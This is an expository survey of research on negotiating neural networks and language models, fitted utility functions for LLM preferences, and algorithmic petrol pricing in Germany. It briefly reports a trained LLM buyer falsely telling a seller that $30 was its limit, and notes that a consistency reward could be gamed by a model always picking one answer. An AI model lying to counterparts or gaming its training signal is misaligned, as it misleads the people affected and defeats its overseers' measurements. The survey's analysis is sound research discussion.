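### Networks that talk, form teams and disagree

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao et al., 2018) trained neural networks to divide a pool of items that each network valued differently. The networks could make formal proposals and exchange symbols that had no fixed meaning. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them does not reduce the sender's reward and binds nobody. Networks rewarded only for their own share learned to reach fair divisions through the formal proposals, but could not use the symbols effectively. Networks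 rewarded for the joint result learned to use the symbols and found the best division.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey less information the further the parties' interests diverge. A selfish negotiator that says "I need the books most" would say the same if it valued them only a little, so its partner learns to ignore the message. Their result fits the pattern of which agents communicate. Bargaining solutions add little to the analysis of networks with a joint reward, because these networks have no conflict to settle.

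Bachrach and co-authors (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared trained negotiators with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group earns. A member's Shapley value is the average amount by which the group's earnings rise when that member joins, taken over all possible orders of joining.

Suppose agents A, B and C have weights of 5, 4 and 1, and any team with a total weight of at least 6 earns 60. A can win with either partner, but B and C cannot win together. A completes a winning team in four of the six orders in which the agents can join, and B and C each do so in one. The Shapley values are therefore 40, 10 and 10. B gets no more than C, although its weight is four times as large, because A can win equally well with either of them.

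The trained agents beat hand-written negotiating programs, and their shares were broadly consistent with the Shapley value. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a successful prediction, because one can compute the Shapley values from the weights and the threshold alone. The prediction can hold only on average, because C gets nothing whenever A and B form a team. The core is another standard candidate, and it requires that no subgroup could do better by leaving. In the example it gives all 60 to A, because C would accept slightly less than whatever B receives.

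*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies what happens when two agents have learned different norms for what counts as a fair deal. For example, one possible agreement might give the agents 10 and 4, another 6 and 6, and conflict 2 each. An agent trained to sustain the highest total accepts only the first agreement and treats any other as cheating, while an agent trained to favour equality accepts only the second. Although both can cooperate, they retaliate against each other and end up with 2 each. In the experiments, agents that cooperated with partners sharing their norm often failed to cooperate with partners that had learned a different one.

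The researchers then trained agents that could follow more than one norm, which raised cooperation considerably. But this could not remove the problem, because an agent that accepts any norm its partner proposes is easy to exploit. Each bargaining solution describes two agents trained on the same norm, because the designers built that solution into their training. For two agents trained on different norms, the formulas predict an agreement, but none occurred.

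### A language model that learned to haggle

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy goods as cheaply as it could. The seller was a copy of the same model that did not learn. The goods came from a dataset of Amazon prices, with 802 products for training and 128 for testing. The buyer had a private budget and the seller a private cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

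$$R=\frac{\text{budget}-\text{price}}{|\text{budget}-\text{cost}|}$$

When the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's share of the surplus, the total gain available from trading. The buyer earned 0 if there was no agreement and −1 if it offered more than its budget, which ended the talks. For some products the cost exceeded the budget, so the buyer did best to walk away. The software blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer could not profit if the seller mistakenly agreed to one.

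Before training, the model tended to open with an offer close to its budget. With $56 to spend on a beauty product, it offered $50, received a counteroffer of $60, and then offered the full $56. After training, it opened at $10 for the same product, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, claimed that it could go no higher, and bought at $30.

Training had four stages. In the first 12 iterations, the buyer learned to make very low opening offers. Between iterations 12 and 20, it demanded so much that the seller kept refusing and many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and the number of deals rose again. From iteration 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90 per cent of the possible deals, after longer conversations.

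| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of surplus in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Qwen 30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 0.37 |

When both parties care only about the expected amount of money, the Nash solution gives each half the surplus, which was far from the trained buyer's actual share. The gap is unsurprising because Nash assumed equally skilled parties with full information about each other, while here only the buyer was learning and each side's limit was private. Since the seller was fixed, the buyer faced an ordinary decision problem, and "best response" describes what it was learning better than any bargaining solution does.

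Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to skill in persuasion. The longer conversations fit that account, but they also fit a buyer that had learned how long this seller holds out before giving way. Deleting the messages and leaving only the prices would help distinguish these explanations. The buyer's claim that $30 was its limit was false. It was also cheap talk, since a buyer with any budget above $30 could say the same, and a fully rational seller would ignore it.

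The skill carried over to other sellers. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. It reached a deal in 75 per cent of talks, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-5.4. The paper also reports 0.41 as the trained buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. The two figures can't both be right under the paper's definitions, because a quarter of the talks earned nothing and an average reward of 0.41 would therefore require a share of at least 0.54. The trained buyer still earned more than GPT-5.4 whichever figure is wrong. Against sellers instructed to beg, to insult or to refuse nearly everything, its rewards were 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12, all well above those of the other models tested.

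### Other markets and other rewards

Liu, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller agent that faced several buyers. It learned to set a high reference price early and probe the buyers to find the more profitable ones. It earned substantially more than leading general-purpose models, partly by bargaining harder and partly by closing deals with the buyers who valued the goods most.

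Bargaining theory explains why the seller gains from probing. Suppose the seller's cost is 20 and one buyer would pay up to 100. If there is no other buyer, the Nash solution sets a price of 60. If the seller could instead sell to a second buyer for 40, its disagreement point rises from 0 to 20 and the price rises to 70. This accounts for the direction of the seller's strategy, but a seller that can outwit its buyers may get a higher price than the formula predicts.

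*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning made a negotiator less greedy. The model was first trained to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled its share of the surplus but lowered the rate of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the rate of deals but lost some of the gain in surplus. The paper attributes this trade-off to the structure of the reward.

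A program's reward can substantially affect how it bargains. Suppose an opponent accepts a demand for a share s with probability 1 − s. A program rewarded with its share does best to demand half, and it reaches a deal half the time. If it also gets a bonus of 0.5 for any deal, it does best to demand a quarter, and it reaches a deal three-quarters of the time. A bargaining solution that ignored the bonus would predict the same split in both cases, because the opponent and the value of the goods are unchanged.

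Rational bargainers can also miss deals that would benefit both sides. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a procedure in which a buyer and a seller each name a price in secret, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If each side's private limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, one equilibrium has them trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 0.25 above the seller's. They then miss 44 per cent of the mutually beneficial deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains and account for only 16 per cent of the total possible gains. When limits are private, a low deal rate should therefore be judged against a benchmark like this one rather than against 100 per cent.

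In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on six kinds of negotiation, again with a fixed opponent. Their method collects a batch of conversations, trains a second model to predict the final result from each message, and uses those predictions as the reward for the next round of training. After up to four rounds of 400 conversations each, returns on new cases rose in all six settings, and in five of them were the highest of any method tested.

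One setting was an ultimatum game in which the responder could make counter-offers. On a scale where 1 means half the money with no delay, the trained proposer's average return rose from 0.80 to 0.99. A return of 0.99 could come from a nearly even split with no delay or from 55 per cent of the money one turn later, since each turn of delay reduces the return by a tenth. Rubinstein's formula does not explain the result. It gives all the money to a party that loses nothing by waiting, which here was the responder, because training penalised only the proposer for delay. The responder, a language model following a prompt, did not exploit this advantage.

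In two settings with several items or issues, the trained models revealed their own private values less often and made more use of what their partners had told them. They also learned logrolling, which means conceding on issues that matter less to them in return for gains on issues that matter more. If a candidate cares mostly about salary and an employer mostly about the start date, both can gain from such a trade. Pareto optimality requires the parties to find every such trade, so the models moved in the direction that bargaining theory predicts. Pareto optimality does not determine how the parties divide the gain.

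### Policies as rows and columns

Results from training against one fixed opponent are incomplete, because a real opponent would adapt. Empirical game-theoretic analysis accounts for this by treating each trained policy as a single strategy in a game. Researchers let every pair of policies play many times and enter the average payoffs in a table. They solve the table for an equilibrium, train a new policy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium, and add it as a new row and column. They repeat these steps until new policies bring little or no improvement.

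Suppose the table starts with a tough policy and a soft one. Two soft policies earn 5 each, and two tough ones earn nothing. When a tough policy meets a soft one, the tough one earns 7 and the soft one earns 3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side is tough 40 per cent of the time and earns 4.2 on average. Training then produces a policy that starts tough but gives way if the other side does not. Against the equilibrium mixture, it earns 3 from tough opponents and 7 from soft ones, an average of 5.4. A player could therefore gain 1.2 by switching to the new policy. This gain is the old equilibrium's regret, and it means the new policy should be added to the table as a third row.

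Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether equilibria can be found from recorded negotiations alone. In their game, two players with private values take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items, and get nothing if they have not agreed after ten turns. The researchers trained several neural networks to predict the game from the records, and treated disagreement among the networks as a sign of sparse data. Their method penalises policies that lead to situations where the networks disagree. It also favours policies against which the opponent's possible responses are well documented, because verifying an equilibrium requires knowing what a player would earn by departing from it.

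They then measured regret in the real game. Lower is better.

| Recorded games | Cautious method | No penalty for uncertainty | No penalty, mixed with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, random play | 4.23 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 2,000, random play | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.83 |
| 2,000, equilibrium players | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.92 |

The cautious method usually did best, but with few records of random play, imitating the recorded players did slightly better. Imitation did worst when the records came from skilled players. Those players followed five different equilibrium policies, and a mixture of equilibria is not generally an equilibrium. A policy that copies some of each can make demands that are incompatible with those of all its opponents, much like the agents that had learned different norms.

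Regret measures how close the players are to a Nash equilibrium, but a bargaining game can have equilibria with very different divisions of the items. A regret near zero therefore does not show whether the players' division matches the Nash bargaining solution. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses bargaining concepts in this kind of training loop. If a designer uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose the mixture of opponents each new policy trains against, any later match between the agents' splits and that solution results partly from that choice. A fair test would be to compute the solution first, train the agents without it, and then compare their splits with it.

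## Choice experiments on language models

Researchers define the reward when they train a negotiating model, but no one has specified how a general-purpose language model should rank outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. To test whether such a model has a stable ranking, researchers make it choose between outcomes thousands of times and fit a utility function to its answers.

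### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, including the two above. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one state over the other. Because there are 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select those likely to be most informative.

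They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Like the model behind the softmax rule, it adds random noise to the utility of each option, but the noise follows a normal distribution and each outcome has its own amount of it. If outcome x has mean utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and likewise for y, the probability of choosing x over y is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

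Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5. The model then predicts that x is chosen over y with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time. If both variances were 2, x would be chosen only 69 per cent of the time. The researchers fit the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and test the result on pairs they left out of the fitting.

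Under this formula, when two outcomes are compared repeatedly, the one with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances, so the formula cannot reproduce cycles. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices contain few cycles.

The model never receives any of the outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues call their data stated preferences. Because each pair is presented in both orders, a model that always answers "A" ends up with a probability of 50 per cent for every pair, the same as a model that is indifferent between all outcomes.

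### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and ordered them by their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores chose more decisively, and a fitted utility function predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss had decided each pair.

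Stronger models' choices also fit expected utility theory more closely. The researchers offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as capability rose, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, for instance when comparing a party's victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by its individual candidates. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

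Linear models could also predict the utilities from the networks' internal activations, with greater accuracy for larger networks. This shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but it does not show that the networks use this information to choose. This is why the experiments on the maze-solving network also included edits to its activations.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, but one of their results fits poorly with the idea that models become more rational as they get larger. When asked to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, larger models gave answers that more closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, under which a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its value today. If k is 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. But if the same two payments are 12 and 14 months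 away, the $1,000 is worth about $455 today and the $1,150 about $479, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. A year later it takes the $1,000 instead, although it has learned nothing new. An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its choice just because time has passed.

### Utilities read from internal scores

Economists normally estimate utilities from choices, but Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read them directly from a model's logits. A logit is a score that a language model calculates for each possible token before drawing one by the softmax rule. If the possible answers are "A" and "B" and the temperature is 1, the log odds of "A" over "B" equal the difference between their logits. This is the random utility formula with logits in place of utilities, so a single run of the model gives the utility difference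 without sampling. For models whose companies do not disclose logits, Buchanan and Foster estimated the difference from repeated choices.

The equivalence alone does not establish that a model has preferences. A model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Rome", but not because it prefers Paris. Logits behave like utilities only if they stay consistent from one menu to the next. Buchanan and Foster tested for this consistency in twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each menu offered investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation.

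All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts. Eleven ranked at least 95 per cent of the tested triples consistently, and Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked 86 per cent consistently.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has the utility

$$V=\mu-\beta\,(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

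A positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, with estimates from about 0.003 to 0.011. A second parameter, κ, measures how much a difference in V changes the logits.

Suppose a client could hold either a portfolio with an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, or one with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. The utility of the riskier portfolio is higher by 6 − 908β. For Google's Gemma 4, β is 0.004, so the riskier portfolio's utility is 2.4 points higher. With a κ of 1.48, the model should choose it about 97 per cent of the time. For Mistral's Ministral 3, β is 0.011, so the riskier portfolio's utility is 4 points lower. But κ is only 0.098, so the model should still choose it about 40 per cent of the time. The client's investment would therefore depend on which company's model gave the advice, even though the client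 had said nothing about risk.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed details that should not affect the choice. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one of the two labels more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. The least biased model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, split it about 58 to 42. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic cost, since the client gets the same portfolio either way. But they also find the bias among nearly identical options, where the order can decide which portfolio the client gets.

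The high consistency scores also depend on a correction for order. Buchanan and Foster presented each menu in both orders and averaged the two results. Suppose a model prefers portfolio X by 1 logit, and being listed first adds 3 logits to either portfolio. X then leads by 4 logits when it is listed first and trails by 2 when it is listed second. The average is a 1-logit lead for X, so the corrected data show a clear preference, but in any single query the model favors whichever portfolio is listed first.

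Adding a third portfolio worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two, which the softmax rule does not allow if utilities are stable. On Buchanan and Foster's index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for the smaller Llama (equivalent to the odds shifting by a factor of 1.17) to 0.12 for Gemma 4 (a factor of about 15). Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not. A measured β is therefore more useful for predicting which of two clearly different portfolios a model will pick than for predicting how often it will pick it.

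### Better versions of the same outcome

A utility function fitted to a fixed list gives each sentence its own number, but the numbers for similar sentences need not be sensibly related. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether they are. They had a language model write six variants of each of a set of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, three with less of whatever made the outcome worth choosing and three with more. For example, if the outcome is that a country holds elections, the variants might range from rigged to entirely fair. After checks by people and a second language model, 100 of these seven-step ladders remained.

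The researchers compared every version with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. If a model chooses somewhat flawed elections over a new hospital, it should also choose fair elections over the hospital. So each version should win at least as large a share of its comparisons as the version one step below it.

It never fell in 59.5 per cent of cases, averaged over 16 model configurations, and the highest figure was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. They could tell which version was better, but their choices often did not reflect this when the alternative was something else.

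A single different answer out of 20 is enough to fail this test, because it lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points. Most failures were probably small, since a curve that moves in only one direction explained 93 per cent of the variation on average. However, a model that always chooses the hospital, no matter how fair the elections are, has a flat curve and passes because it never contradicts itself. The curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its high score may be partly due to often giving the same answer at every step.

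These results are compatible with the good fits that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a Thurstonian model treats occasional contradictions as noise. But they do not support the claim that coherence grows with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train smaller models to copy larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

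The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote their training text. If so, the inconsistency resembles the cycles that appear when a single reward has to represent several people's judgements.

### The task around the question

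People seldom ask a deployed model for its preferences in isolation, so Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the choices inside a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each of five models could reason briefly before choosing. A neutral version contained only the question.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from life expectancy to which country "has better vibes". Each model's choices on each trait were compared between every two contexts, and differed significantly in 37 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was the least. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more than average when writing a video script, and those of the Global North more than average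 under the neutral question, so the neutral question also introduces a bias.

A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The ranking of outcome categories stayed much the same, but rankings within a category changed considerably. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

Exchange rates are fragile because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues assume that N units of a good X have the utility

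$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

From curves like this, they estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b's. If a is 0.5 and d is 1.15, the rate is 10. If a new context reduces d to 0.70, the rate falls to 4, a change of about the size that Trhlik and colleagues measured. Yet if the noise in each comparison has a variance of 1, the model's choices between equal numbers of the two goods change little, favouring the same good 76 per cent of the time instead of 87. The direction of a bias can therefore be much more reliable than an exchange rate like ten to one.

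It is debatable whether sensitivity to context is irrational. A sentence that suits a school essay may not suit a video script, so a writer with stable values could choose differently for the two. One could also treat "a video script that praises Kenya" and "a school essay that praises Kenya" as different outcomes, just as one can defend the fruit trader by giving a quince at noon its own utility. But then the utilities from the neutral question don't cover the video script, and predicting what a model will write in a given setting requires measuring its choices in that setting.

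### What reinforcement learning contributes

More capable models usually differ from weaker ones in size, pretraining and later training, so a trend across models cannot show which of these made their choices more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models also have utilities more similar to each other, and they suspect this is because developers pretrain on overlapping text.

Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 before and after post-training. The pretrained version passed the ladder test in 10.1 per cent of cases, and the finished version without reasoning passed in 79.5 per cent. The two scores are not comparable, because the researchers scored the pretrained version by the probabilities it assigned to the answers and the finished version by the answers it gave. Probabilities can dip very slightly from one step to the next and fail the test, while counts out of 20 often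 stay level and pass.

Other measures suggest that much of the effect was already present after pretraining. A significant trend along the ladder appeared in 87.4 per cent of cases before the later training and 79.1 per cent after it. Even if the scoring had been the same, the comparison could not have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, because the later training normally combines it with imitation of example answers.

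The same study compares six models with reasoning switched off and on:

| Model | Win rate never falls, off and on | Significant trend, off and on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% and 58.2% | 86.1% and 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% and 74.3% | 82.3% and 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% and 58.6% | 77.2% and 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% and 80.1% | 63.5% and 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% and 74.0% | 89.6% and 74.3% |
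| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% and 70.7% | 79.1% and 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. Reasoning raised the first measure in five of the six models, but it lowered the second in all six. Reasoning probably makes the models' answers more uniform, which flattens the curves. Flat curves pass the first test but have no trend. Some of the gain may still be real, since reasoning also made the GPT-5.4 models' choices easier to predict.

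Companies often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, but comparing a model with its reasoning switched on and off measures the effect of thinking before answering, not the effect of that training. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers could train one copy of a pretrained model by imitation and another by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, then score both in the same way.

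The evidence on beliefs is more direct. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Chandak and co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events. The model's forecasts became less open to exploitation by bets, although the training did not target consistency. Rewarding accuracy can have this effect. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 too, and its penalty is the sum of the squared errors. The penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Answering 0.5 to both questions would reduce it to 0.50 in either case, so training pushes the model towards probabilities that add up to 1. Preferences have no correct answers to be scored against, so a reward for accuracy does not push them towards consistency in the same way.

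### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes training language models to make choices that satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem. Such a theorem states that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. An engineer can therefore generate artificial choice problems, check the model's answers against the axioms and penalise violations, without knowing the right answers or asking people for feedback.

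For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. Against the forecasts for rain above, a bettor can stake half a unit against each. One bet wins 0.3 and the other loses 0.2, so the bettor is sure to gain 0.1, which is the penalty. If the model's probabilities are consistent, no bettor can guarantee a profit and the penalty is zero.

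For purchases, Andrews suggests a penalty of one minus the efficiency index used with GARP. The fruit-buying program with an efficiency of 0.8 would get a penalty of 0.2. A third penalty applies when choices under uncertainty don't fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

A model can avoid such penalties without becoming useful. For example, a model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP, even when the user wants only one of them. Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model may have terrible beliefs and goals, and that the penalties can only supplement other training. He also advises checking consistency within one role at a time, since a model's choices as an economist need not be consistent with its choices as a biologist.

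Ajayi and colleagues also hope to use their ladders as a training signal. Their current measure would be risky for training, because a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the ladder and always choosing the outside statement. A reward would have to require both that the model's choices respond to the improvements and that they never reverse.

Engineers can also train a model towards particular preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama on the choice probabilities implied by a chosen β. One target was close to risk-neutral and the other was more risk-averse, and they report that the model's choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on American census data. The model's political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training data. In both experiments,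 training after pretraining changed which options the model chose, but neither experiment required the model to do anything to obtain the outcomes it had learned to choose.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder when an outcome they strongly prefer is at stake, as one might expect of a person. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. On held-out pairs, the utilities predicted the model's choice 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent.

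The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that were identical except for the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

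The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality. A rate of 50 per cent means no difference.

| First prompt and second prompt | How often the first won | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome and less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do well and no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer and "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
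| Harmful outcome and no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The interval in the first row is consistent with at most a small effect. The win rate also did not rise with the difference in utility between the two outcomes. Models competing to save 1,000 people did no better work than models competing with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays did not help either. Exhortation did improve their work on the same tasks, so they weren't already doing their best.

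The exhortation result shows that the models could write better, but not necessarily that anything motivated them. They may have improved because developers train models to follow instructions, and a request for excellent work is an instruction. The same training may explain the main result. If it rewards a good essay equally whatever the user says will happen afterwards, it does not teach the model to write better for one cause than for another.

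The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, which shows that they sometimes respond to what is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid helping with them, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal. In three of the four areas, even the less preferred outcomes were good deeds, such as saving a different species. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that utility has no consistent effect on effort across the outcomes tested, but models might still respond to outcomes they rank far below all of those tested.

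Other behaviour matches stated preferences better. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked Anthropic models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In some sessions, the researchers added costs and rewards. The models' stated preferences correlated with where they went and what they read, more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and co-authors (2026) found that a model's preferences predicted its donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on its task performance.

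The successful cases (choosing a room, recommending a charity and naming a painting) all require the model to select one option from several, much as it does when researchers elicit its preferences. Writing a better essay to bring about an outcome is different, because the model has to treat the outcome as a reason to do something else well.

A fitted utility function therefore supports predictions about a model's further choices in the same format and, less confidently, about similar choices in other settings. On present evidence, it does not support the claim that the model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. That claim needs to be tested in an experiment where the model can affect the outcome, but only by doing more than naming the option it prefers.

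## Evidence from real markets and live competitions

In choice tests, language models never receive the outcomes they choose between. In a real market, a bad price costs a firm money, and no experimenter selects its competitors. But researchers who study real markets rarely know how a firm's program learned, what reward it received or how it computes prices.

### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

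Two of them explain the method in a summary for competition lawyers, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They tracked four markers at each station: the number of price changes per day, the speed of its responses to competitors, its response to changes in the oil price, and its response to changes in the local weather. For each marker, a statistical test found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A single break could have other causes, such as a new manager, so a station counted as an adopter only if at least two markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition. Some breaks will coincide by chance, but chance would not explain why most of them fell in the summer of 2017, just as the software reached the market.

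Stations that adopted the software may also differ from other stations in ways the data do not show. For example, a good manager might both buy the software and raise the station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters. This removes the influence of individual managers, but not the effect of other changes headquarters made at the same time.

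Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should have gained too if it had merely forecast demand or costs better.

The size of the effect is less settled. The figures below come from an earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), from Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted paper, and from the announcement of Ershov's webinar for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute.

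| Source | Stations classed as adopters | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | About 30% | About 9% | About 38% |
| 2023 summary | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% |
| 2024 webinar | Not given | Not given | 30% |

The draft used three markers instead of four and looked at full adoption only in two-station markets, which may explain some of the differences.

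### What the prices cannot identify

The researchers did not observe the software itself, and they don't know whether competing stations bought the same program or different ones. Developers disclose little about their software, although Clark and Ershov expect that many of the programs use reinforcement learning.

Their evidence about the mechanism is that, where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but not more likely to follow a price rise. Part of this result follows from the method, because faster responses to competitors were one of the markers used to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative because it does not follow from the method.

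Yet a program can match price cuts without having learned anything. Suppose two stations each sell 50 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €5 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns €9 an hour until the other matches the cut, and €4.50 an hour after that. If the other station takes 20 hours to respond, the first gains €80, which it loses over the next 160 hours at the lower margin. If the response takes one hour, the gain is only €4 and is lost in eight hours. A simple rule to match any cut at once would therefore make undercutting much less attractive.

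In the simulated markets, economists could stop a program's learning, force it to cut its price, and calculate the best response to its rival. They can't do this with the German records, which are consistent with a learned reward-punishment scheme, a fixed matching rule, or programs that keep prices high for some other reason.

### How long the change took

Assad and colleagues report in their draft that margins started to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing software. They take this delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. The delay could also have occurred because station owners gradually gave the software more freedom or because suppliers changed its settings.

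If prices change hourly, a year has 8,760 periods. The simulated Q-learners needed at least several hundred thousand periods. The faster neural-network programs that Frick studied needed about 50,000, or nearly six years, and even then they had learned to deter price cuts in only some cases. Both would take longer than the couple of years that the German change took. The comparison is rough because commercial programs, unlike the simulated ones, first train on historical data.

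Frick also points out that the discount factors used in simulations make little sense when periods are this short. With half-hour periods, a factor of 0.99 per period implies that a firm values profit a year from now at about 10⁻⁷⁷ of profit today, even though 0.99 seems to describe a patient firm. His own programs maximise average profit instead, which avoids the problem.

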